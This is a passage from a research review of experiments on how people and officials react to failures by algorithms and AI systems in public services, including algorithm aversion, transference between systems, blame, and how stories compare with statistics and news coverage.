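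In the estimation and reasoning tasks, participants who saw a person make a blatant mistake also avoided that person afterward, much as they avoided an algorithm that made the same mistake. This weakens the idea that people hold algorithms to a special standard. It conflicts somewhat with Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021). *To err is human, not algorithmic* describes people as losing more trust in an erring algorithm than in an erring human. The type of error may explain part of the disagreement, since people could forgive a human forecaster for being somewhat off and still drop one who makes an absurd mistake.

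#### Failures at tasks that people find easy

Dreyfuss and Raux studied why such mistakes influence people so strongly, and proposed that people judge an AI system as they would judge another person. Someone who fails an easy arithmetic problem is probably bad at mathematics in general, but failing a hard problem is much weaker evidence of this. The inference works for people because tasks that most people find easy are easy for nearly everyone who is competent.

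A made-up example shows how strong the inference can be. Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students fail 2% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while weak students fail 20% and 80%. One failure on an easy problem raises the probability that the student is weak from 50% to 91%, but one on a hard problem raises it only to 62%. Now suppose an AI system is also equally likely to be strong or weak, but its errors don't depend on how hard people find a problem. A strong system fails 20% of all problems and a weak one 40%, so one failure on any problem raises the probability that the system is weak from 50% to 67%. Someone who judges this system as they would a student will overreact to a failure on an easy problem.

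Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to a 2023 version of ChatGPT. The people got 67% right on average and ChatGPT got 82%. ChatGPT failed at about the same rate, around a fifth, on problems people found easy and problems they found hard. Separate groups of participants then estimated the chance that either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person had answered particular problems correctly, and were paid small amounts for accuracy.

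Participants' estimates of success averaged 80% for ChatGPT and 64% for a person, and 43% of the estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%. Participants also wrongly expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard. They then learned whether ChatGPT, or the person, had solved one other problem, and revised their estimate. After a failure, the estimate fell further if the failed problem was easy for humans. The regression results imply that this extra drop was roughly 5 percentage points for ChatGPT and about 11 for a person.

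This design approximates the effect of a single incident better than a run of 15 forecasts does, because participants learned of exactly one failure. The type of failure mattered for both humans and AI, but more for humans, which fits the finding that people also avoid a person after a blatant mistake. Participants' inference from the failure was sound for the human but unsound for ChatGPT.

The same habit can lead people to use an AI system too much. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants assign each of 60 problems to a human or an AI system and see the result. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers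 presented it as a neutral "black box". Participants who thought of the AI as a person seem to have taken its success on hard problems as proof that it could handle easy ones.

A field experiment used an AI chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. About 900 current or expectant parents saw real conversations in which the chatbot had misunderstood a question. Other parents had rated the answers equally useless, but some misunderstandings were more reasonable than others. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food.

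Participants who saw the unreasonable mistakes lowered their estimates of the chatbot's performance by 80% more than those who saw reasonable mistakes, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49%. The chatbot's answers were useful in a large majority of cases, so a strange mistake was little guide to the quality of the next answer. Only 1.3% of those who saw unreasonable mistakes and 3.3% of those who saw reasonable ones went on to use the chatbot. These shares represent about 6 and 15 people, so they are weak evidence about lasting behaviour.

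*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites similar evidence from a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues, in which people underestimated the reliability of automated detectors that missed objects in easy-looking images. But *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did not find the expected effect. In that experiment, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram.

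The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Participants who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents, and those who had seen errors on complex diagrams bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was some sign that errors on simple diagrams lowered participants' ratings of AI's usefulness slightly more than errors on complex ones, and they may have mattered more to people who seldom read or watch anything about AI.

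The results may differ because these participants saw ten attempts and then a summary with the percentage of errors, while participants in the mathematics experiment learned only of a single failure. If so, showing people the aggregate data reduces the extra damage from an absurd error. Anthis and colleagues did not vary whether people saw the summary, so their experiment cannot confirm this. They suggest that the pattern of errors was about equally easy to notice in both groups, and that people may accept a tool's strange errors if they can predict them.

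The bids also varied little with the error rate. Under the uniform prior described earlier, one failure in ten implies an 83% chance of success on the next try, which makes that try worth about 42 cents. Five failures in ten imply a 50% chance, which makes it worth 25 cents. The value of a try fell by 17 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they had some reason to discount the failures and successes they had seen. Still, they underreacted to performance data, which is a different problem from overreacting to a single failure.

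Research on blatant mistakes implies that the errors that damage trust most are those a lay person can recognise, which need not be the most harmful. If a benefits chatbot answers a question about rent support with advice on dog licences, the citizen will notice and ask someone else, but if it quotes last year's income limit, the citizen may believe it and lose money. The outdated limit is also less likely to become a news story and more likely to go uncorrected.

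### Objections that do not depend on errors

A reaction to mistakes is only one reason people may prefer a human to an algorithm. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) call this reaction asymmetrical forgiveness and list four other reasons. People may want to make a decision themselves, or feel it is wrong for an algorithm to decide certain matters, such as bail or asylum. They may also believe that experts know things an algorithm cannot use, or not understand why algorithms perform well. The evidence cited for asymmetrical forgiveness comes mainly from Dietvorst's experiments and one later study that followed users over time. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that people forgive doctors and lawyers partly because they expect humans to err, and partly because they will need a doctor or lawyer again.

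The other four mechanisms can operate before an algorithm has made any mistake. A citizen who thinks that no machine should decide who gets bail will oppose the system whether its error rate is 5% or 0.5%. After a widely reported failure, they may cite it because it is easier to argue about than a moral conviction. A survey taken only after the failure would probably record the failure as the cause of their opposition.

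### From a participant's bonus to a public decision

The participants in all these experiments were in a considerably different position from a public official. Choosing the person over the model in Dietvorst's first experiment would have cost a participant 40 cents on average. Only the participant bore that loss, and they didn't have to justify their choice to anyone. An official who keeps a fraud-detection system exposes other people to its errors, and may have to defend the decision to a legislature, a court or a family on television. Fear of blame could therefore make officials react more strongly to a single failure than the participants did.

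Officials also have options that the experiments left out. Participants could usually only use the algorithm or reject it, whereas an agency can suspend a system for a month, check similar cases for the same error, fix the fault and resume using the system. Agency staff can also ask for figures that no participant received, and when a decision takes months, their initial alarm has time to fade. These differences would tend to make an agency's response milder than the participants'.

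Who takes part may matter less than the setting, but there is little evidence on this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the US public with people at West Point. The two groups rejected correct advice from an AI system about equally often (45.1% for the public and 44.4% for West Point). These rates measure reluctance to follow good advice, not the reaction to a known failure, and cadets may respond differently from agency directors. The national security experts in the experiments by Logg and colleagues did differ from lay people, so professional experience may matter more than belonging to a public institution.

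Workers also have a career motive for overriding algorithms, which a short experiment cannot reproduce. In the model in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024), a worker's choice to follow or override an algorithm reveals something about their skill. Less skilled workers would forecast better by following it, but they sometimes override it to protect their reputations. A caseworker in that position has a reason to welcome news that the algorithm has failed.

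Participants in these experiments watched the algorithm themselves or saw its output, whereas most citizens learn of a government system's failure from a news report about a stranger. The experiments measured trust only in the algorithm that had erred, so they do not show whether distrust spreads to other systems (algorithmic transference). Survey experiments that describe a public body's failure to participants are closer to how most citizens learn of one.

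## Survey experiments on failures by government systems

In these experiments, participants read a short text about a public service and then answer questions. Researchers vary one detail at random, such as whether an algorithm or a person made a mistake.

### Does one algorithm's failure count against others?

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested whether people generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. Unlike Dietvorst and colleagues, they asked about a different algorithm from the one that had erred, usually one in another state. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total, and preregistered their plans before collecting data.

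The first three studies adapted news stories about real algorithms. Half the participants read a version in which the word "person" replaced "algorithm". In Study 1a, participants read about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. They then rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky was to miscalculate disability benefits, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). In Study 1b, participants read about errors in Universal Credit, a British benefit, and were asked about Social Security in Arkansas. In Study 1c, people with a background in technology read about a Michigan couple who were fined $10,000 after being falsely accused of unemployment fraud, then rated the fraud checks in their own state.

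The table shows the average ratings in these studies and the two that followed.

| Study | Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.48 |
| 1b, Social Security | 300 people, matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.51 |
| 1c, fraud checks | 202 people in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.52 |
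| 2, unemployment benefits, with a general error rate | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.67 |
| 3, as Study 2 | about 200 online workers | 5.28 | 4.39 | 0.89 |
| 3, with a note that systems differ | about 200 online workers | 4.64 | 4.45 | 0.19 |

The gaps in Studies 1a to 1c are each about 0.35 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about an algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference. The effect is modest, but it was about as large among people who work with technology as in the general public.

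None of the studies had a group that read about no failure, so some of the gap may have existed beforehand if participants already expected algorithms to miscalculate benefits more often than people do. The human version of the story was also rather odd, since it described one employee whose calculations settled the benefits of a whole state. A reader could reasonably infer little about staff in Kentucky from such an employee. A later study partly addresses this problem with the human story by adding a group that read about a failure by a brand. The average rating was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand, so people also generalized less from an organisation than from an algorithm.

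Study 2 controlled for prior expectations by first telling all participants that between 35% and 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate. Participants then read that a state review had found most of the Michigan algorithm's (or person's) calculations to be wrong. The gap was 0.55 standard deviations, larger than in the first three studies.

The study is weaker evidence against using aggregate performance data to reassure people than it may seem. The error rate covered calculations by both people and algorithms, so participants could still assume that algorithms did worse than average. Every participant saw the same rate, so the study cannot show whether a lower one would have reassured them. Study 2 also described the failure through a review that found most calculations wrong, which summarizes many cases rather than presenting one salient incident. Only the stories about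 Dobbs and the Michigan couple described what happened to a named victim.

### Perceived sameness

Longoni and colleagues attribute transference to how people think about groups. Social psychologists have found that people see groups they do not belong to as more uniform than their own. If all algorithms seem alike, one failure seems to reveal something about the rest. In Study 2, participants rated how similar the algorithms (or people) doing such work across the country were. The average rating was 5.60 out of 7 for algorithms and 4.46 for people, and this difference statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap.

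Two other explanations had less support. Participants attributed the algorithm's decisions to internal causes more than they did the person's, but this did not explain the gap. Ignorance of the technology did not explain it either, because people who scored well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalized as much as those who scored badly.

Participants rated similarity after predicting another failure, so some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. Study 3 is better evidence because it changed perceived similarity directly. Some participants read an extra note saying that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have little in common. The note cut the average rating for another algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64 and had almost no effect on the rating for another person. The remaining gap of 0.19 between the two ratings could be due to chance, but with about 100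 people in each group, a true gap of half a point is also possible.

This result also makes it less likely that the whole gap comes from a general dislike of algorithms. Someone who thinks that no algorithm can calculate benefits properly has no reason to be reassured by hearing that algorithms differ. Still, dislike has some influence. In Study 4, which reused the Universal Credit story, Longoni and colleagues first measured how uncomfortable participants were with new technology, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.41, and the gap was statistically significant only among participants who scored above 3.17.

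Whether transference is a mistake depends on how similar the systems are. Longoni and colleagues call it perhaps unwarranted, because agencies hire different contractors or build their own software. But agencies also copy each other, as Oregon did with Allegheny's score. An Oregonian who read about a fault in Allegheny's tool had good reason to wonder whether Oregon's tool shared it. The note in Study 3 would have misled that reader. An agency could honestly use such a note only after checking that its own system lacks the defect that caused the failure elsewhere.

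### Human oversight

In Study 5, 304 participants read that most disability benefit calculations in Michigan had been wrong, then read about a plan in Ohio. When an algorithm had failed in Michigan and another would make the final decision in Ohio, participants rated the chance of errors at 5.39 on average. The average was 4.60 when people filled both roles, and 4.30 when an algorithm had failed in Michigan but Ohio's would only assist the person making the final decision.

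Longoni and colleagues conclude that human oversight eliminates transference. Their design supports a narrower claim, because in the text participants read, the failed Michigan system had no human overseer. Participants learned that Ohio had a safeguard Michigan lacked, so they had good reason to expect fewer errors there. Many public-sector systems, including Allegheny's, already leave the decision to staff. If one of these systems failed publicly, another agency could hardly reassure people by saying that its own staff also make the final decision. No study in the series tested that situation.

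### Willingness to apply and trust in the agency

Citizens usually can't choose whether an algorithm or a person handles their case, but they can decide not to apply. Participants in Studies 6a to 6c therefore read about a failure elsewhere and then rated whether they would use a service in their own state. On a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely), a nationally representative sample averaged 3.15 for disability benefits if an algorithm would do the calculations and 2.63 if a person would. The difference was twice as large among parents and expectant parents who answered about cash assistance for families (3.97 and 2.93). For complaints to a consumer protection agency, the difference was 0.8 points.

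Another study used a scenario loosely based on Allegheny County, in which the police, not child-welfare staff, relied on an algorithm or a person to prevent child abuse. After reading about a failure there, participants rated their trust in Rhode Island's police on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 2.52 if Rhode Island used an algorithm and 4.02 if it employed a person. This difference of 1.13 standard deviations was the largest effect in the series.

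Transference, the expectation that the next algorithm would also fail, explains only part of these results. It accounted for between 24% and 30% of the difference in the three studies on applying for services and the one on trust. The rest could have other causes, including a belief that algorithms should not make such decisions. Everyone read about a failure before answering these questions, so we cannot tell how much the failure lowered trust. The gap of 1.5 points in the child-abuse study may already have been large before participants read anything.

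Few researchers outside the original team have tested transference. Longoni and colleagues repeated their Study 1a with residents of the state in the story and again found a gap. The closest independent test is *The AI Double Standard* (2024), which examines immoral behaviour by an assistant instead of errors by a government. In one of its two experiments, misconduct by one AI assistant lowered people's opinion of AI assistants in general about as much as misconduct by one human assistant lowered their opinion of human assistants. In the other, people generalized from the AI but not from the human.

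In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (2023), Treyger, Taylor and colleagues asked Americans about decisions on jobs and unemployment. Respondents judged algorithms more harshly than humans for identical decisions, mainly because they thought algorithms made more errors and were less transparent. Those with more exposure to algorithmic decisions, especially ones they considered unfair, were more sceptical about the future of such systems. This is consistent with transference, although respondents were reacting to unwelcome decisions rather than proven errors.

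### Who gets the blame

Officials who fear blame will want to know whether relying on an algorithm could reduce it, and legal scholars have worried that it could. If a released defendant commits another crime, the judge could point to the risk score if she had followed it, but would have to explain why if she had overridden it.

Two preregistered experiments in the United States used a story about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver later kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving crash. In some versions the judge decides alone, and in others the judge follows or rejects advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge.

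Following an algorithm's advice did not protect judges from blame in either experiment. In the first, with nearly 2,800 respondents, judges who followed an algorithm's advice to grant probation were blamed more than judges who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. For judges who rejected an algorithm's advice to jail the driver, the difference was about 6%. Following or rejecting a probation officer's advice had similar effects. The second experiment, with about 1,400 respondents, also found more blame in both cases, but the differences could have been due to chance.

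Many respondents seem to have thought that judges should have relied more on their own judgment. In the second experiment, this view statistically accounted for about two thirds of the extra blame on judges who followed the algorithm, though the researchers warn that such estimates are fragile. When a judge rejected the algorithm's advice, the respondents who most trusted experts assigned about a third more blame than those who trusted experts least.

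Officials may not know about these findings. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges were about 50% more likely to make a lenient bail decision in borderline cases when an algorithm recommended leniency, and suggested that they expected the recommendation to reduce the blame they would receive. If Albright is right, judges act on a fear of blame that the survey experiments do not support. The experiments also covered only one type of error. They did not include a defendant who was jailed needlessly, since nobody can know what that person would have done if released.

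Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, ran a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, where a scandal over an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. Participants did not hold public organisations to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. But they assigned an organisation more responsibility for an algorithm it had developed itself than for one developed outside. An agency may therefore be able to avoid some blame by buying its algorithm from a contractor.

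The Dutch and American results may not hold everywhere. In an experiment with 1,098 Chinese citizens, participants blamed the authorities less for an administrative error if AI had made the decision or assisted with it. They blamed the authorities more when they were told how deserving the victims were. News stories about failures often include details about victims that performance reports usually omit, so the second result may matter more for public-sector AI than the first.

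### Personal experience and new information

People can also form views of government algorithms from dealing with algorithms outside government. In early 2023, researchers tested this with over 1,500 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers first gave their opinions on using algorithms instead of officials for decisions such as parole, food stamps and police patrols. They then applied for a $3 task, which most of them preferred to a $1 alternative. Either an algorithm or a named staff member told them which task they would get. The assignment was actually random, and both tasks involved the same work.

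Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied and put in less effort than those with a human boss. Some complained that an algorithm could not know how well they would perform. Yet the two groups' views on government algorithms did not differ in a survey several days later that appeared to come from a different employer. This was true even of workers the algorithm had turned down for the better task.

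The work included a second experiment, in which each worker read and classified eight expert comments. Seven of the eight were favourable to AI for some workers and unfavourable for others, while a control group read about fashion. Unlike the workers' own experience, the comments changed opinions, and the change was still measurable four to seven days later. Compared with the control group, support for letting an algorithm decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction was 12 percentage points higher among workers who read mostly favourable comments and 8 points lower among those who read mostly unfavourable ones. Views on using algorithms for parole and restraining orders hardly changed.

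Sceptics became more favourable after reading the positive comments, and supporters became less favourable after reading the negative ones. Among workers who read mostly positive comments, 26% named one about AI's accuracy as the most persuasive, more than named any other. This is mildly encouraging for an agency with good performance data, but the comments were experts' general statements about AI, not measurements of a particular system, and no worker had to weigh them against news of a failure.

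The workers' unchanged views seem to conflict with algorithmic transference, because a bad experience with one algorithm did not spread to others. Differences in the study designs could explain this. Longoni and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had made mistakes and immediately asked about another algorithm with much the same job. The workers disliked an algorithm's decision but could not prove it wrong, and they answered questions about very different tasks days later. Transference may therefore be limited to similar systems, or may fade within a few days. If it is limited to similar systems, a scandal over a fraud-detection algorithm would threaten other fraud-detection systems more than it would threaten a system that schedules street repairs.

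### Objections without a failure

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) show how far opinion can move when nothing has gone wrong. Their 1,198 British participants each read three texts, on tax administration, welfare benefits and risk assessment in bail decisions. Some texts described how officials do the work now. Others described how AI could do it and emphasized the advantages. The rest described the same advantages but added a paragraph on one risk: that the government would come to depend on AI and lose its own expertise, that people could not effectively challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

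Describing only the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also increased the feeling that citizens were losing control over important decisions by about 0.4 points. When any of the three risks was added, trust fell below its level for the texts about officials. The sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4, and between 66% and 71% of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

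The drop followed a general warning that mentioned no victim, error rate or specific mistake. A publicised failure might work partly the same way, by drawing attention to existing problems. A story about a family that could not get a false fraud charge reversed also shows how hard it is to challenge the system. An agency could address that objection with a quick and independent appeal process, but not by citing its error rate.

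The risks outweighed the benefits in these texts, but this does not prove that bad news always outweighs good news. Participants read only the benefits and risks that Wuttke and colleagues had written, and a stronger account of the benefits might have had a larger effect. In the experiment with online workers, positive comments about AI had a somewhat larger effect than negative ones.

### From survey answers to government decisions

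In most of these experiments, participants answered questions minutes after reading one text. In a real controversy, the agency responds, opponents bring up further cases, and most citizens are paying attention to something else. Only the experiment with online workers checked whether opinions lasted, and it followed participants for about a week, much less time than government decisions often take.

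The survey questions also differed from those that officials face. Longoni and colleagues asked whether another algorithm was likely to make mistakes, but not whether the state should stop using it. Someone could expect an algorithm to make many mistakes and still want to keep it because the staff make more. Blame may not have political consequences either. In the first experiment on judges, respondents blamed a judge slightly more for following the algorithm, but were no less willing to vote for that judge.

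Average ratings can also hide the reactions of the people who most influence a decision. A minister would probably not worry about a half-point shift among 300 respondents, but might worry about 30 angry callers or a lawsuit. Treyger and colleagues found that people were slightly more willing to take legal action over an unfair decision by an algorithm than over one by a human. None of the experiments observed an official deciding whether to keep a system.

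No published experiment appears to have varied both whether participants read about a failure and what error rate they were given, which would be the most direct way to compare how the two influence opinion. Longoni and colleagues did not vary the error rate, and Wuttke and colleagues did not present participants with a failure or an error rate.

A simple survey experiment could compare the effect of one visible failure with the effect of a higher error rate. Researchers could describe a fraud-detection system to four groups and tell all of them that human investigators wrongly accuse 3% of claimants. Two groups would learn that the system wrongly accuses 1%, and two that it wrongly accuses 5%. In each pair, one group would also read about a family that the system had falsely accused. Everyone would then say whether the agency should keep the system. If the family's story reduced support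 as much as the increase from 1% to 5% did, one incident would have influenced people as much as a fivefold difference in the error rate. If the story made a difference only at 5%, people would be using it as a reason to look at the figures. Asking agency directors and legislators the same questions would show whether they react differently from the public.

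## Studies of stories, statistics and news coverage

Most research on whether a single case influences people more than a statistic is about product reviews, health messages, public services and natural disasters, not AI. But it also examines how long people remember a figure compared with a story, and whether news coverage changes what a government does. The survey experiments on algorithms mostly left out both questions.

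### What people remember after a day

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2022), Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann asked online participants about three invented products, one of them a restaurant. Participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review of each product was positive. They knew that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible starting guess was 50%.

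Participants then read a statistic about one product, a story about another and nothing further about the third. A statistic might be that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. A story gave the verdict of one randomly selected review, followed by six or seven sentences about the reviewer's experience. In one story, a man called Justin gets stale fish and a rude waiter and decides never to go back.

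Each participant made one estimate immediately and another the next day, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $30. They learned nothing new in between, so any change had to come from memory. The table shows how far the average estimate was from 50%, in the direction the information supported. It covers the roughly 580 people whose story was entirely positive or entirely negative, matching the review's verdict, and excludes those who read mixed or neutral stories.

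| Information | Shift at once (points) | Shift a day later (points) | Remembered its type and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 | 5.6 | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 | 12.3 | 61% |

In the working paper version of *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, a statistic had slightly more influence than a story at first, but less than half as much a day later. The published version (2024) reports almost the same result, with a statistic's effect falling by 73% after a day and a story's by 32%.

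Participants did not overreact to the stories when they first read them. They had so little other information that one review justified changing their estimates by about 19 points on average, even ignoring the details of the story. Their beliefs became distorted later, when they forgot the statistics. For an agency, however, one more failure in 10,000 cases justifies almost no change.

Participants mostly either remembered a piece of information or forgot it entirely. Among those who correctly recalled what kind of information they had received and whether it was positive or negative, statistics had lost barely more influence than stories. Graeber and colleagues attribute the difference in recall mainly to interference, because people easily confuse one set of numbers with another but are unlikely to confuse a story about stale sushi with other information. The gap in recall grew when participants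 had to keep track of six products instead of three. Emotion probably matters less, since 49% of participants remembered stories with neutral content, still far more than remembered statistics. Asking people to imagine a typical review while reading a statistic made its influence last longer but did not change their first estimate.

If the same thing happens with public-sector AI, a legislator who hears a dozen error rates at a committee hearing will soon forget most of them but still remember the family in the newspaper. Forgetting should matter less in formal decisions. Officials write information down, whereas Graeber and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted doing so, and an agency's staff can show the director the evaluation again on the day of the decision. No participant received both a story and a statistic about the same product, so the experiment does not show which of them people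 believe when the two conflict.

### Stories that people know to be irrelevant

Oregon's officials read about a tool in another state. People in that position may be influenced by a vivid story even if they know it has no bearing on their own system. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) tested a simple version of this with 1,500 participants and four invented companies. For each company, participants saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a paragraph of praise or criticism. They then learned whether the analyst had been talking about that company or a different one.

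If the recommendation or story was about a different company, people's estimate of the company's quality should have returned to 50%. On average, it stayed 1.3 points away after a bare recommendation and 4.2 points away after a story. The story still had an effect in a later experiment in which people knew before reading it that it was about another company. The extra effect of a story was 3.5 points on video and 2.4 in text, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra effect disappeared when the stories were neutrally worded. Follow-up questions suggested that some people were affected without noticing, because those who denied that the story had influenced them still showed about a third of the average effect.

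Some of what looks like algorithmic transference may therefore be a general effect of vivid stories. That effect cannot explain all of it, because Longoni and colleagues told nearly identical stories about algorithms and people and still found that readers generalized more from the algorithm. The effect of vivid stories is also small, about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and participants had to show that they understood the rules before taking part. The effect could be much larger for newspaper readers, who may see the original story but never a correction.

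### When a case persuades more than a figure

Whether anecdotes or statistics are more persuasive depends on the subject. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 61 earlier papers. Anecdotes were more influential when people were emotionally engaged, for example because a threat was severe, concerned health or affected them personally. Statistics were more influential when the threat was mild, unrelated to health or affected other people.

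Under these conditions, the effect of a failure is easy to predict for some public systems. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a recycling centre, its overall accuracy should count for more than the one mistake. Child protection is harder to predict. A child's death is about as severe as a threat can be, but most citizens will never have a case with the agency, so the danger affects other people. The minister is personally affected, though, because their job may be at stake. Freling's results would suggest that decision-makers are therefore more susceptible to the anecdote than the average voter, although none of this research tested ministers.

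An earlier meta-analysis of health communication, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than narratives did, while narratives had more influence on what people intended to do. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) likewise found that narratives increased people's intention to act. Narratives also raised their perception of risk, especially on video. Statistics affected attitudes less consistently, and their effect was stronger when the figures had a local focus.

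An official could thus believe a reassuring error rate and still feel compelled to act on the case in the news. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, beliefs about accuracy similarly explained only part of people's reluctance to bet on the model. But someone who decides to see a doctor after reading a health leaflet needs nobody's agreement, while cancelling a public system usually involves lawyers, contracts and a budget, which gives colleagues many chances to bring up the figures again.

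### Citizens and politicians as readers of performance data

For *Human Interest or Hard Numbers?* (2017), Olsen ran several experiments within a large, nationally representative Danish survey about public services. When citizens evaluated an organisation, they strongly preferred statistics to individual cases. Yet the cases sometimes had a stronger effect on their evaluations and often engaged them more emotionally. When asked to recall recent information about public services, they described personal stories and experiences in more detail than statistics.

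An agency that surveys the public about its fraud-detection algorithm may therefore hear that people want error rates, publish them, and find that the case of one wrongly accused claimant still dominates the discussion. Olsen concludes that performance data will not automatically displace media stories and personal experience, but the earlier experiments Olsen reviews show that such data do affect citizens' attitudes.

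Olsen cites work by Bækgaard and Serritzlew on motivated reasoning, in which people interpret performance figures to suit what they already believe. Someone who thinks benefit fraud is rampant may see a false accusation rate of 1% as impressively low, while someone who distrusts the welfare agency may multiply that rate by the number of claimants and be appalled by the total. More data could therefore leave them disagreeing as much as before. Public managers also often rely on news stories, informal meetings and casual observation as well as statistics, according to other research that Olsen cites.

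Researchers have less evidence about elected politicians. James, Olsen and colleagues, in *Behavioral Public Performance*, write that governments introduced performance measurement without understanding well how people use the numbers. If elected officials respond mainly to bad figures, as Nielsen and Moynihan found, a low error rate might do little to protect an agency director after a scandal, even if a high one would have caused trouble on its own.

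Voters may give politicians a reason to respond to incidents instead of preventing them. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US election results with government spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness. By analogy, a governor who paid for two years of testing before launching an algorithm could expect little credit for the failures it prevented. Voters would be much more likely to notice if the governor suspended the algorithm after a failure. The analogy is loose, because people who receive relief money know they have received it, whereas few voters directly gain anything when an agency suspends a system.

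### News coverage and disaster relief

*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) measures what a government did, whereas the studies above measure what people think, remember or intend. It begins with two storms in India. The first killed 250 people and affected 40,000. American television covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which made its victims eligible for relief. The second, in May 1999, killed 278 people and also affected 40,000. On the day it struck, a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, and the networks covered the shooting extensively but did not cover the storm. The storm's victims got no relief from the US government.

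Eisensee and Strömberg analysed 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The United States gave relief after 19% of them. Disasters that appeared on the evening news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief, but the news coverage may not have caused most of that gap. Worse disasters attract both more journalists and more aid, and the gap fell to between 13 and 16 points once the researchers accounted for the numbers of people killed and affected. Some of the remaining gap could reflect suffering that the data did not capture. Officials who already wanted to send aid might also have alerted the press.

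#### How busy news days solve the problem

Eisensee and Strömberg needed something that changed the coverage of a disaster without changing how much help it deserved. They used the Olympic Games and a measure of "news pressure", the number of minutes that evening broadcasts gave to their top three items, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. A celebrity trial in Los Angeles, for example, makes an earthquake in Peru less likely to get on television without making it less severe.

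When the top three news items took up 2.4 more minutes, the chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day.

Dividing the effect of busy news on relief by its effect on coverage gives the effect of coverage itself. Suppose that busy news causes 4 in every 100 disasters to lose coverage and 3 in every 100 to lose relief. If busy news affects relief only by displacing coverage, then roughly three quarters of the disasters that lost coverage also lost relief because of it. In the full calculation, which also uses the Olympics, coverage raises the chance of relief by 68 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect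 could be as low as about 20 points.

That large effect applies only to borderline disasters, which the networks would cover on a quiet news day but not a busy one. A catastrophe like the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to receive relief anyway, and many small disasters had no chance of receiving it. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage probably raised the probability of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points on average.

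The method fails if busy news affects relief other than through coverage, for instance because a national crisis distracts officials as well as journalists. That is less plausible for the Olympics, and the results held when the researchers removed the four summer Games that had created political controversies. They also removed the busiest third of each year's news periods, and the estimated effect of coverage on relief changed little, though it became less precise. Neither news pressure nor the Olympics was significantly related to the number of people killed or affected.

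#### What would carry over to public algorithms

Histories of AI systems have no equivalent of the Olympics, which change how much coverage a disaster gets for reasons unrelated to the disaster itself. A serious failure attracts reporters and also gives the agency a reason to act, so we would see cancellations after bad press whether or not the press mattered. An official who wants to drop a system can also leak its failures. In the disaster data, the raw gap of 29 points was about twice the gap between disasters with similar death tolls and numbers affected. A simple comparison of publicised and unpublicised AI failures could be at least as misleading.

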